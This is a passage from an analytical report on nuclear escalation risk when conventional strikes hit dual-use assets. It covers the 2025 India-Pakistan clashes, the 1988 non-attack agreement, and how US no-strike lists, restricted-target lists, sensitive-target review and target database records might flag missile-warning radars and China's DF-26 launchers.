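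One of the bases India reportedly struck was Nur Khan, near Islamabad. The base has ordinary military value because it hosts transport and refueling aircraft, but it is also close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites a New York Times report that top American officials became particularly concerned after this strike. Even a strike on the base alone could cause alarm, because a missile that can hit a runway can also hit a nearby office building, and Pakistan's leaders could not be sure that India would stop at the base.

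The United States, which has close ties with India but no alliance, was already trying to mediate. Vice President J.D. Vance had called Modi to warn of a "dramatic escalation." On May 10, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defense minister then said that no meeting had taken place or was scheduled. The announcement may have been a nuclear signal to India and the United States, or it may just have reflected confusion within the government. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

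Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first against a conventional attack, but its defense minister had said in April that it would do so only under "a direct threat to our existence." India's strikes fell well short of that. The role of nuclear fear in ending the fighting is less clear. If the strike on Nur Khan frightened American officials into pushing harder for a ceasefire, it may have helped end the war. India disputes the American account, and its foreign ministry rejected Trump's claim that he had averted a nuclear conflict.

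The reports about Kirana Hills are much weaker. Pakistan used the site for nuclear testing in the 1980s, and Indian accounts describe it as a warhead storage site connected to the neighboring Mushaf air base at Sargodha. Social media users claimed India had attacked tunnels there with loitering munitions and penetrating weapons, according to The War Zone's *Claims swirls as India and Pakistan assess results of latest conflict* (2025). India did hit the air base, but Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, denied that India had hit the hills, "whatever is there." The International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025).

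The agency's statement does not rule out an attack on the tunnels, because a bomb that collapsed a tunnel entrance would probably release no radiation. Still, there is no good public evidence that India attacked them. Bharti also thanked reporters for telling him about a nuclear installation at Kirana Hills and said, "we did not know about it," according to The Independent. He was probably joking, but if he was serious, India could hardly have had the site on a list of places to avoid.

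### The list that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every year each gives the other the coordinates of the places it must not hit. They have a working no-strike list without inspections, even though they have fought repeatedly.

The India-Pakistan agreement grew out of a fear of preventive attack. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb Pakistani uranium enrichment plants. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, recounts that Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's nuclear program, warned his Indian counterpart in Vienna in 1983 that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai if India attacked the installations near Islamabad. Each country could threaten to spread radioactive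 material near one of the other's major cities. In December 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's facilities, and three rounds of talks turned the promise into a treaty.

It is very short. Each country must refrain from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to," the other's nuclear installations, directly or indirectly. The text, available as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), covers:

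- power and research reactors
- plants for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing
- any other installation with fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials "in any form"
- establishments that store significant quantities of radioactive materials

Every January 1, India and Pakistan tell each other the latitude and longitude of their sites, and they must also report any change. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India suspected this was a way to introduce inspections, and Pakistan dropped the clause to finish the deal. As a result, the two countries have no standing body to settle disputes about whether a site belongs on the list.

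Mehmood argues that the lists constrain military planning in practice because a commander who wants to attack a listed site needs formal permission from the government, which slows the decision and gives diplomats more time. He also presumes that both militaries load the coordinates into their missiles, artillery and aircraft as locations they cannot strike. That would closely resemble a software restriction on targeting, but he infers it from how a military would sensibly comply and does not document an actual system.

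Writers disagree about whether the lists leave out military sites. Mehmood says the two countries exchange coordinates without distinguishing peaceful from military use. Dalton (2017), in *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement*, thinks neither side declares the places where it stores and operates nuclear weapons. These claims are partly compatible, because an enrichment plant that makes bomb material clearly falls under the definition, while a warhead depot does so only on a broad reading of "materials in any form," and a government that depends on hiding its warheads will not tell its enemy where they are. Indian and Pakistani analysts also suspect that each side has left one enrichment plant off its list. Since the lists are secret, nobody outside the two governments can check.

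The agreement omits missile garrisons, command posts and radars unless they hold nuclear material, so its definition would not have protected Nur Khan or the Strategic Plans Division. The words "aimed at" leave another gap. If India bombed the runway at Sargodha and a stray missile damaged a listed site nearby, India could argue that it had kept the agreement because it never aimed at the site.

Mehmood concluded in 2024 that India and Pakistan had complied with the agreement in peacetime and in conflict. The war of May 2025 was a harder test, and there is no confirmed attack on a listed installation. It is unclear how much the agreement contributed, because fear of radiation and reprisal would have discouraged such attacks anyway. The Indian state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) that the two governments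 exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive year on January 1, 2026, less than eight months after the ceasefire.

A similar agreement could work for some of the assets that the 1988 agreement omits. No state will list its mobile missiles, but large early-warning radars are fixed, and anyone with commercial satellite images can find them. Russia would reveal almost nothing by giving another government the coordinates of its radar at Armavir. But an agreement between Russia and Ukraine would lack the reciprocal threat that helped produce the 1988 agreement, because Ukraine, unlike the United States, has no such radars for Russia to spare in return.

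### Does the record refute the fear?

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue from both logic and history that entanglement poses no significant risk of inadvertent nuclear war. They wrote before all four of these episodes.

Kroenig and Massa mainly dispute the idea that a state will use its nuclear weapons early if it fears losing them. They call this a false dilemma, because a threatened state can also surrender, negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, hide its missiles, send submarines to sea or raise its nuclear alert level. Launching a nuclear attack is usually worse than any of these. If the other side can retaliate, an early launch invites the nuclear strike the leader feared. A state might instead fire only one or two weapons to shock its opponent into stopping, but Kroenig and Massa answer that such a strike works mainly by threatening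 more to follow, and a state about to lose its arsenal cannot make that threat convincingly.

They add that entanglement may make war safer. Dual-use launchers mean an attacker would have to destroy more targets in a disarming strike, which makes such a strike less tempting. An attacker who fears escalation may also leave dual-use systems alone.

Kroenig and Massa point to decades in which states used dual-capable weapons without causing nuclear escalation. American B-29 bombers, the type that dropped the first atomic bombs, flew conventional raids in the Korean War while Soviet pilots fought them. India used nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 jets against Pakistani forces in the 1999 Kargil conflict and again in later clashes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition carried out what Kroenig and Massa call perhaps the most complete destruction of a country's command and control in modern warfare.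 Saddam Hussein could have used his chemical weapons before he lost the ability to give the order, but he did not.

Most of these cases provide little evidence about the question that matters for target restrictions, which is how a defender reacts when conventional bombs destroy its own nuclear forces or warning systems. The B-29s and Mirages show that a defender can come under attack from an aircraft that might be carrying a nuclear weapon without assuming that it is. Only the Gulf War involved a thorough attack on command and control, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Iraq also faced three nuclear-armed opponents, which gave Hussein a strong reason not to use chemical weapons regardless of what happened to his headquarters. Kroenig and Massa themselves call the case an imperfect analogue.

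The strikes on Russia and Pakistan are better evidence because both states had nuclear weapons and some of the targets supported their nuclear forces. They give Kroenig and Massa some support. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after an attack of a kind its own doctrine listed as possible grounds for nuclear use, or after it later lost a noticeable part of its bomber fleet. This is evidence against the view that a single strike on an early-warning radar would probably lead to nuclear war.

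But four episodes cannot rule out a risk that most people would find unacceptable. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, which is probably far too high, all four would still have passed without it about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 1% each, the figure would be about 96%. The absence of nuclear use therefore does little to show which risk is closer to the truth. Acton made a similar point about the radars when he warned that an uneventful outcome should not obscure the danger.

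The episodes are also a biased sample. Ukraine and India carried out attacks they thought they could survive, and we have no record of how a defender would have responded to attacks that seemed too dangerous to try.

A war between the United States and China would differ from these cases in two important ways. First, neither Ukraine nor India could plausibly have disarmed its opponent with conventional strikes on that scale. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that history contains no large war between nuclear powers, and no case in which dual-use weapons could have disarmed an opponent. Second, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not have seen a blinded radar as the prelude to a Ukrainian nuclear attack. To fear a nuclear attack, it had to suppose that Washington was behind the strike. If American missiles blinded a Chinese radar, Beijing would know that the United States was responsible.

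Part of their argument about China is also less convincing now than it was in 2021. They argued that China was poorly prepared to launch on short notice because it did not routinely assign warheads to its missile units and lacked a robust early-warning system. The Pentagon's newer assessments of China's alert forces weaken both points. China's greater readiness removes some of the practical obstacles to a hasty first strike, though it does not make one rational.

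The two sides partly agree on how a threatened state might respond. Kroenig and Massa list nuclear alerts and veiled nuclear threats as alternatives to launching, and Acton also considers such responses more likely than a launch. Kroenig and Massa concede that putting forces on alert or delegating launch authority could plausibly lead to an accidental detonation, and that this may deserve further study. They still advise the United States to keep dual-use systems on its target lists and to tell its adversaries to expect attacks on them in a major war.

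## How no-strike lists, restricted lists and reserved approval work

Kroenig and Massa's advice to keep dual-use systems on American target lists raises no basic legal problem. The law of war lets an attacker strike an object whose nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action. Missile silos, nuclear command bunkers and warning radars normally do so by their nature, and no rule protects a radar merely because its loss would frighten the enemy's leaders. The attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

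The legal status of an asset affects which safeguard suits it. In US doctrine, the no-strike list is mainly for objects that the law protects. Nuclear forces and their command systems fit better on the restricted target list, which attaches conditions to attacks on lawful targets, or under a rule that reserves approval for senior leaders.

### Objects that forces may not attack

The American military's instruction on no-strike lists is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Staffs can produce a rough first draft of a list by searching the target database for certain category codes. The core codes include those for hospitals, schools, dams, refugee camps, embassies, places of worship and nuclear power plants. A longer table of the most sensitive objects also has codes for sites that train astronauts or support human space flight. Neither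 the core codes nor the longer table has a code for missile bases, missile-warning radars or nuclear command posts.

Almost anyone involved in a campaign can propose an entry for the no-strike list, including military units, intelligence agencies, allies and civilian departments. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees checks that proposed sites have the right category codes. The geographic combatant commander, who leads the US command for that region, approves the list. If an unverified site is at risk, the command can list it at once and check the details later.

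Removing an entry from the no-strike list is harder than adding one. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can do it. They usually do so because the enemy has started using the object for military purposes, such as storing weapons in a school. Before a strike, the command must record the time and reason for the removal, add a second category code that marks the object as hostile, and move the object to a target list.

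Most of these entries rest on law, but policy can also put an object on the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include objects if attacking them would damage relations with coalition partners or the local population. They also let the president or the secretary of defense modify the protected categories "as the military or political situation dictates." A president could therefore add missile-warning radars without a change in the law.

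NATO also uses a no-strike list, and its targeting doctrine calls for particular care when a target is near something on the list (NATO 2016). The United States entered a reservation to that passage over the legal basis it gives for the duty to minimize collateral damage. The passage derives the duty from distinction, which requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians, while the United States derives it from proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm.

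Putting the radars on the no-strike list would give them strong protection, but it could weaken the protection of hospitals and other objects on the list. Crews learn that listed objects are off limits by law unless the enemy misuses them. If the list also contained obvious military targets, crews might start to treat all its entries as negotiable.

The *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* includes an older example, the Joint No-Fire Target List from the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Defense Department's 1992 report to Congress on the war, analysts at US Central Command compiled the list in close coordination with national intelligence agencies and the State Department. It covered historical, archaeological, economic, religious and politically sensitive sites in Iraq and Kuwait. Analysts also searched within six miles of each planned target for schools, hospitals and mosques, so that planners would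 know where to take extra care. The "economic" and "politically sensitive" categories are broad enough to include sites that the law did not protect, so the list is a precedent for combining legal and policy restrictions. It did not protect Iraq's nuclear program. American aircraft bombed the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in the first days of the war.

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, forbids attacking a nuclear power station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A station loses this protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its core no-strike categories include nuclear power plants. The article does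 not cover warhead depots, research reactors or nuclear command posts, so it gives little protection to most nuclear-related assets.

### Lawful targets with conditions attached

A restricted target is a valid military target that forces may attack only in certain ways or with further approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept operational, political, environmental and intelligence reasons for a restriction, among others. An intelligence agency might want to spare a transmitter, for example, because listening to the enemy's messages is more useful than silencing them. Political reasons are the best fit for restricting attacks on a missile-warning radar.

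Each entry identifies the target, the effects that forces may not create, the organization that requested the restriction, the reason for it and the authority that can approve an attack. If the entry for a radar forbids only bombing, for example, an electronic warfare unit could still jam the radar and leave the enemy just as blind.

Commanders of the air, land and naval forces in a campaign can nominate targets for the restricted list. The joint force commander is responsible for what goes on it but can delegate approval to a targeting board. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require a procedure for adding and removing targets but do not name one official who must approve every removal. Anyone who wants to exceed a restriction needs approval from the headquarters that set it. A restriction set by a headquarters close to the fighting is therefore easier to lift than one set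 by the regional command or Washington.

The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make an entire target list ineffective. An air planner could cite this warning to argue against a restriction. For example, if the enemy needs only one of its three radars to track American satellites, bombing two may achieve very little while the third is off limits.

American targeting staffs use the term "dual-use" differently from this report. To them, a dual-use target serves both military and civilian purposes, like a power grid or a national telephone network. A radar that supports both nuclear and conventional forces is purely military by that definition, so a staff officer who searches the files for dual-use targets may miss it.

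### Approval by the secretary of defense or the president

The Pentagon's main form of reserved approval is the sensitive target approval and review process, or STAR. Combatant commanders usually set the criteria for sensitive targets in their plans, orders or rules of engagement (the campaign's instructions on when forces may fire). The Joint Chiefs of Staff list collateral damage, political or diplomatic repercussions, environmental hazards and adverse public reaction as the likely grounds. If a planned strike meets the criteria, it goes to the secretary of defense or the president.

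Some triggers require little judgment. A strike is automatically sensitive if the weapon's effects might cross a national border and planners cannot prevent it. A commander could write an equally simple rule for strikes on any radar that warns of nuclear attack, which is close to what Kuhn wants the Pentagon to study. Without such a rule, someone on the staff has to notice the problem and persuade colleagues that the political repercussions are serious enough to treat the strike as sensitive.

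A "time-sensitive" target is one that the joint force commander wants to hit quickly because it poses an immediate danger or will soon be gone. A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive. The Joint Chiefs' example is a ballistic missile site where the expected collateral damage exceeds the limit. The staff then has to wait for Washington's approval even though the strike is urgent.

| | No-strike list | Restricted target list | Sensitive-target review |
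|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ground | Legal protection, sometimes policy | Operational, political, environmental or intelligence reasons to limit attacks on a lawful target | Expected civilian, political or environmental harm above a threshold |
| Who can add a target or object | Many organizations nominate; the regional commander approves | Subordinate commanders nominate; the joint force commander or a delegated board approves | Combatant commanders set the criteria and identify targets that meet them |
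| Who can lift the protection | The regional commander or a designated representative | The headquarters that set the restriction | The secretary of defense or the president approves the strike |
| When staffs check | Phase 2, and again before the attack in phase 5 | Phase 2, and before the attack if a restriction applies | Mainly phase 3, before the commander's decision |

### Estimating collateral damage

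The most detailed published check is the collateral damage estimate, which predicts harm to civilians and protected objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff build it around five questions:

1. Have forces positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as a radioactive plume within the weapon's range of effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack avoid the damage?
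4. How many civilians would the strike kill or injure?
5. Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander need to decide?

To answer the second question, analysts look up a distance called the collateral effects radius, which reflects the weapon's effects and its likely delivery error. They measure that distance outward from the target to mark a hazard area. If the area contains no protected object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, they move to the next of five levels, which uses more detailed data and puts more restrictions on how the crew may attack.

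At the first three levels, the threshold is a 10% chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. Level 4 focuses on people inside buildings and allows less than 1% structural damage to those buildings. Crews can reduce the danger by setting the bomb to explode after it has buried itself, changing the direction of attack or moving the aimpoint. If these measures are not enough, analysts estimate casualties at level 5. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike becomes sensitive if the estimate exceeds the casualty cut-off in the rules of engagement.

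Suppose a crew plans to hit a radar with a guided bomb that has an effects radius of 300 meters, and the nearest civilian home is two kilometers away. (Both numbers are invented.) The estimated danger to local civilians would be low at an early level of the assessment. That estimate would be correct, but it would give nobody a reason to refer the strike to Washington.

A nuclear warhead depot might get more attention than the radar, which contains no radioactive material, because the Pentagon has specialists who estimate how such material would spread. The method estimates only the weapon's physical effects around the target. One could argue that the proportionality judgment should also include civilians who would die if the strike led to nuclear war, but considering those deaths would take a separate political judgment.

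Defense Daily reports that Pentagon doctrine dropped the casualty cut-off in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told the publication that such a value is a "forcing mechanism" for discussing civilian casualties. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous. There is no comparable number for escalation that would force a discussion about striking a radar.

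### One radar in a planned strike

In a deliberate strike on a large, fixed radar that warns of missile attack and also tracks satellites, for example, the staff has time to take the target through the whole targeting cycle.

In phase 1, the commander makes protecting American satellites one of the campaign's objectives. The Joint Targeting School teaches that the commander should also give guidance on restricted targets and the no-strike list while the staff is developing the operation plan. This guidance is the earliest opportunity to protect missile-warning radars as a class, before an analyst has done any work on attacking a particular one.

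In phase 2, an analyst studying the enemy's ability to attack satellites nominates the radar and opens an electronic folder on it. After more work on the folder, the radar goes on a list of candidate targets. The command can then ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking that the folder describes the target's function correctly.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this vetting optional because examining every target would overload the agencies. They intend it for targets that the commander considers likely to be mischaracterized or dual-use. An agency's warning does not limit the commander's authority to attack. This keeps responsibility with one person, but an analyst who knows why the radar matters can only advise against the strike, not stop it.

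Another Pentagon targeting manual has a more relevant rule. Commanders selecting targets must consider how the adversary will probably react to losing them, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. For this radar, a good assessment would include the possibility that the enemy's leaders might fear a nuclear strike, but one that covered only repairs or backup radars would also seem to meet the rule.

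Next, a board validates the radar by checking that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The radar passes because it is a lawful target that helps the enemy attack satellites. It can then go on either the joint target list, which has no restrictions, or the restricted list. This choice matters more than any later check, because later checks mostly enforce existing restrictions. The command also compares its lists to make sure that no object is both a target and a no-strike entry.

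In phase 3, specialists choose a weapon and estimate that collateral damage will be low. If the commander's criteria classify missile-warning radars as sensitive, the staff refers the strike to the secretary of defense or the president. If the criteria cover only civilian casualties, the decision stays with the command.

In phase 4, the intelligence agencies get another chance to object, especially if a long time has passed since validation. They can raise concerns at the targeting coordination board. The joint force commander or a delegate then approves the prioritized list, which may include the radar.

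In phase 5, the unit plans its mission and confirms that the radar is still at the location given in the folder and still worth attacking. Someone also checks the latest no-strike list. The radar will not be on that list unless a political leader has added missile-warning radars. If it is on the restricted list, the unit needs the approval named in the entry. If it is on the ordinary target list, the attack goes ahead.

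### The same radar with an hour to decide

Suppose planners leave the radar out of the first week's strikes. On the eighth day, the enemy destroys an American satellite. Intelligence officers think the radar helped and expect another attack within an hour, so the operations center switches to dynamic targeting.

The first three steps of the kill chain are easy because the staff already knows about the radar. Staff can find it in the database, confirm its location and check whether it is still transmitting.

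Almost all the safeguards fall in the fourth step, when the commander decides whether to engage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the staff to:

- validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement
- check the no-strike and restricted lists
- estimate collateral damage
- consider the consequences of attacking any weapons of mass destruction
- coordinate with other forces in the area

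Staffs can do some of these checks in parallel with earlier steps, but checks that took days or weeks in the planned strike now have to fit into part of an hour, along with choosing a weapon and finding an aircraft.

The no-strike check is also firmer than the restricted-list check. Under the 2015 instruction, a command must check every dynamic target against the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for a check against the restricted list only "when applicable." They may mean only that many targets have no restrictions. But an officer has to look at the restricted list to find out whether it applies, so the wording is poorly suited to rushed decisions.

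If the radar has a restricted entry, the staff must contact the approving authority. If they cannot reach that person, the restriction still forbids the attack, although the commander would be under great pressure to find another justification. If the radar is on the ordinary target list, it will probably pass every check. The vetting and validation happened earlier, when striking the radar was less urgent, and the staff may have no time to repeat them.

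A mobile radar that arrived overnight would be even harder. It might have no folder and no entry on either target list, in which case the staff would find no restriction and would have to work out its function from scratch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require enough intelligence to satisfy operational and legal needs, but a staff could meet that standard by establishing only that it is an active enemy radar. If the aircraft that detects the radar also carries weapons, finding and identifying it can happen almost simultaneously, with a much shorter approval process.

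In the fifth step, the crew attacks. Crews keep checking the target's identity until they release their weapons, and they should report any change that affects the decision. A crew might abort if a bus pulled up beside the radar, but it would have no reason to abort over the radar's nuclear role unless someone had told the crew about it.

### Self-defense and emergencies

The published rules let forces attack an object on the no-strike list without first moving it to a target list if the strike is urgent and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the object for military purposes. They also allow this if troops are under fire from the object. The secretary of defense can limit these exceptions in the rules of engagement.

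The Joint Chiefs of Staff also state that collateral damage estimation does not limit a commander's right of self-defense, though the force used must not exceed what is necessary to respond decisively to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They say the method should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. These provisions make sense for a platoon taking fire from a school, which should not have to wait for a headquarters to update its database.

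Self-defense exceptions are harder to apply to nuclear-related assets. A missile-warning radar cannot shoot at anyone, so a commander who invoked self-defense would need evidence that it was guiding an attack. The case is much stronger against a launcher preparing to fire. But if the launcher carried a missile like the DF-26, the commander might not know whether the missile was nuclear, and Americans could die while the commander waited to find out. I know of no published rule that settles whether self-defense overrides a restriction meant to prevent nuclear escalation.

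In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also list weapons of mass destruction among the targets that can require an immediate response. They say a commander in a major campaign may accept more risk to civilians and friendly forces in order to attack such weapons faster. That could be reasonable against a state that is about to fire a few chemical missiles. But against a state with a large nuclear arsenal, a fast attack on one launcher would leave many others and give the enemy's leaders less reason to hold them back.

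More generally, commanders must follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. They must still obey the law and direct orders, so a restriction is more secure in an order from the president than in a doctrinal manual.

### What remains classified

The Pentagon has not published the sensitive-target instruction, CJCSI 3122.06. Outsiders know about it mainly from references in other documents and from the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing that draws on an earlier version. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the slides while seeking records on drone strikes. Manes filed them in court, in *Manes Declaration Exhibits* (2010), with a letter from a Pentagon lawyer, who wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones like those fired by other aircraft. So at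 least then, using a drone did not exempt a strike from the ordinary process.

Restricted-list entries for current war plans are also secret, as are most of the rules of engagement and the criteria commanders use to identify sensitive targets. This secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the restrictions could exploit them, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether any US command restricts attacks on missile-warning radars, or whose approval such an attack would need. The published instructions date from 2015 and 2018, and later versions may contain safeguards that these lack.

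## How a target record shows a nuclear role

A restriction on striking missile-warning radars protects a radar only if someone has recorded that it warns of missiles. The planner who proposes the strike has probably never studied that radar and relies on a database entry, which an analyst may have written years earlier for a different war plan.

### What a record contains

The American rules for writing these entries are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). For a fixed site, analysts must provide at least:

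- an identifying number, which combines a "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number with a suffix that separates one facility from another at the same place
- a category code for the site's main function
- the coordinates of its center
- a description of the site and its importance to the enemy's wider system
- the dates when an analyst first produced the target folder and last updated it

If someone later reviews the folder and finds it still correct, they add a "revalidated" date. In normal planning, analysts must recheck the images and diagrams every five years. In a crisis, they must recheck the relevant ones as quickly as possible before operations start. A missile unit can change its weapons in much less than five years, and its buildings may look the same afterward.

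A nuclear role should appear under the site's function, but the format makes it easy to miss. Each record lists one main function. If a site has several, analysts either choose a single function that covers them all and describe the others in a free-text statement, or create a separate record for each. Suppose a radar tracks satellites and also warns of missile attack. With two records, a planner looking for ways to protect American satellites may open only the satellite-tracking record. With one record, the warning role may appear only in free text, where a search by category code would not find it.

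Analysts also tend to describe a site's importance to the enemy system they are studying. The Joint Chiefs' sample record covers a fictional communications relay in "Country X." It lists the relay as one of six in the country's air defenses, along with its ability to take over some duties of a higher command post and its distance from the nearest transformer station. An analyst could fill in the whole record without asking whether nuclear orders pass through the same relay.

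Analysts grade their confidence in each remark they add. If they forget to enter a grade, the system records "Truth Cannot Be Judged," so a planner who sees that grade cannot tell whether the analyst had doubts or left the field blank.

### No published marking for escalation risk

An escalation-risk flag would be a marking on a target record that warns of a nuclear role and calls for further review. No published American doctrine appears to define one. The 2016 standard describes many types of remark, but none for this purpose. It does include a warning, in bold type, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" (quoted in Aftergood, 2016).

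The closest equivalent to a flag is the "expectation statement," in which analysts predict what a strike will achieve. They must answer five questions, including what political disadvantages to expect and how the adversary will react. The Joint Chiefs' sample answers set an undemanding standard. For a fictional shipping company that moves weapons for terrorists, the political effects are "currently unknown," and the expected reaction is that the terrorists will look for other transport.

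Analysts can also record a strike restriction based on political considerations, but only after the official who validates the target decides to impose it. Another optional remark covers harmful side effects that the collateral damage estimate leaves out. In the shipping example, these are bad publicity and damage to alliances.

The procedure for protecting intelligence sources would be a better model. Before a target goes to the intelligence agencies for vetting, its folder must contain a statement of what intelligence the United States would lose by striking it, even if it is only "none identified at this time." The agencies must then say whether they know of any such concern. If an agency does, the commander may put the target on the restricted list. The Pentagon could add a similar question about nuclear roles to this existing process.

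Under this procedure, if no agency raises a concern, the record shows that none was submitted during vetting. A hurried planner could take this to mean that someone had checked and found nothing. An escalation-risk flag modeled on the procedure would need separate entries for "checked, no nuclear role found" and "not checked."

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require vetting for military units and equipment that clearly perform a military function. That is sensible for a tank, which is unlikely to be mistaken for something civilian. But a missile launcher is just as clearly military, and skipping the vetting removes a chance for an agency to point out that it can fire nuclear weapons. For fast-moving operations, the Joint Chiefs tell forces to keep a standing list of sensitive objects and check it before attacking. The list's stated purpose is to reduce risk to friendly assets, but a commander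 could presumably add nuclear-capable missile brigades to it.

A marking could also exist in secret, for example in the unpublished instruction on sensitive targets, which a Joint Chiefs of Staff index of directives (2017) lists as Secret.

### The old database and its replacement

The records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages. C4ISRNET (2018) put its age at about 20 years, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* dates it to the 1980s. According to Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019), the database ran on physical servers spread over several networks, and analysts entered data by hand.

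DIA is building a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which will use cloud computing and machine learning to automate much of that work. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the transition is years behind schedule. Straight Arrow News reports that the military used records from both systems to build target lists for the 2026 war with Iran.

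An expert who learns that a radar has a nuclear role may not be able to add that to its record. Only an organization formally responsible for a core record can change it, and everyone else must submit a request. Some intelligence agencies do not write to MIDB at all. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, as The Decoder also reports. When an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, an analyst's note about the school was in a separate tool.

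After someone enters a flag, the software that planners use still has to display it. Hundreds of applications depend on MIDB, according to OODA Loop, and DIA designed the core of MARS to run alongside it during the transition. An application written before the flag existed might not show it. If only one of the two databases contained the flag, a planner looking at the other could miss the warning.

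Automation could fix some of this. Software could copy a new flag to every linked record and remind analysts when the evidence for it was getting old, but it could not record a nuclear role that nobody had discovered.

### Why China's DF-26 is hard to label

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DF-26 appears to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role. But it lists the number of DF-26s that will have a nuclear mission among the main uncertainties in predicting the size of China's arsenal.

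The DF-26's name does not show whether a missile is nuclear or conventional, because there is no publicly declared sub-designation for each type of warhead, as Pollack and LaFoy note in *China's DF-26*. The launcher may not show this either. CSIS describes a later model with a separate hinged cover over the warhead, which may make loading easier. Nuclear and conventional payloads typically go in the same kind of finned reentry vehicle.

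Labeling whole brigades as nuclear or conventional may not work, because a brigade may have both roles. Popular Science's *China’s ambiguous missile strategy is risky* quotes Acton on evidence that at least one brigade, the 646th at Korla, does. The evidence comes from a 2017 report by Chinese state television, so it may not describe how the brigade operates now.

China may have little interest in making its nuclear missiles easier to identify. The Diplomat (2020) suggested that Chinese leaders may like mixing nuclear and conventional missiles partly because of the danger it creates. An attacker who cannot tell the missiles apart may hesitate to strike any of them.

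In a report on foreign nuclear threats, DIA warned that mixing nuclear and conventional capabilities "raises the potential for inadvertent escalation," and called the DF-26's swappable warhead unique among China's nuclear-capable systems, according to The Washington Times. DIA also manages MIDB, so it would be well placed to add a warning to the records of DF-26 units.

Kroenig doubts that entanglement poses a significant danger. But in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, Kroenig and Rosenstein describe China's doctrine for using its dual-capable missiles as "opaque" and think these missiles complicate American judgments about escalation.

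The most practical solution is to record whether a launcher can carry a nuclear warhead, not whether it is carrying one today. Kristensen and colleagues think China stores nearly all its nuclear warheads away from the launchers, so a DF-26 in the field probably has no nuclear warhead on most days. But that could change overnight, while the missile's ability to carry one stays the same. The drawback of flagging every DF-26 is that many of the launchers may only ever fire conventional missiles at ships and bases.

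### Moving launchers, shared links and secret evidence

A database record for a missile base has fixed coordinates, but launchers leave their bases in a crisis. If a drone finds a launcher under a bridge 100 kilometers away, the drone's operators see a vehicle with no nuclear flag, because the flag is on the base's record. Target folders have a section for units and equipment associated with a site, which could help an analyst connect the launcher to the base. The analyst would still need to know where the launcher came from, or at least its type.

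A shared communications link is harder still to classify, because its nuclear role may not be visible. A buried cable looks the same whether it carries telephone calls, orders to an air-defense battery or orders to launch a nuclear missile. The enemy can also reroute messages, so a relay that carries no nuclear traffic in peacetime could become essential to nuclear command after an attack cuts the main line. A target record that was accurate on the first day of the war would then be wrong.

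The United States may know about a target's nuclear role but not want to record it in the target folder. Suppose an intercepted message reveals that a relay carries nuclear launch orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify target material according to what protecting its sources requires. They also tell producers to use the lowest proper classification so that allies can use the material. Including the intercept could prevent some of the strike's planners from seeing the folder, but omitting it would give them a folder that looked complete and lacked the most important fact, the relay's nuclear role.

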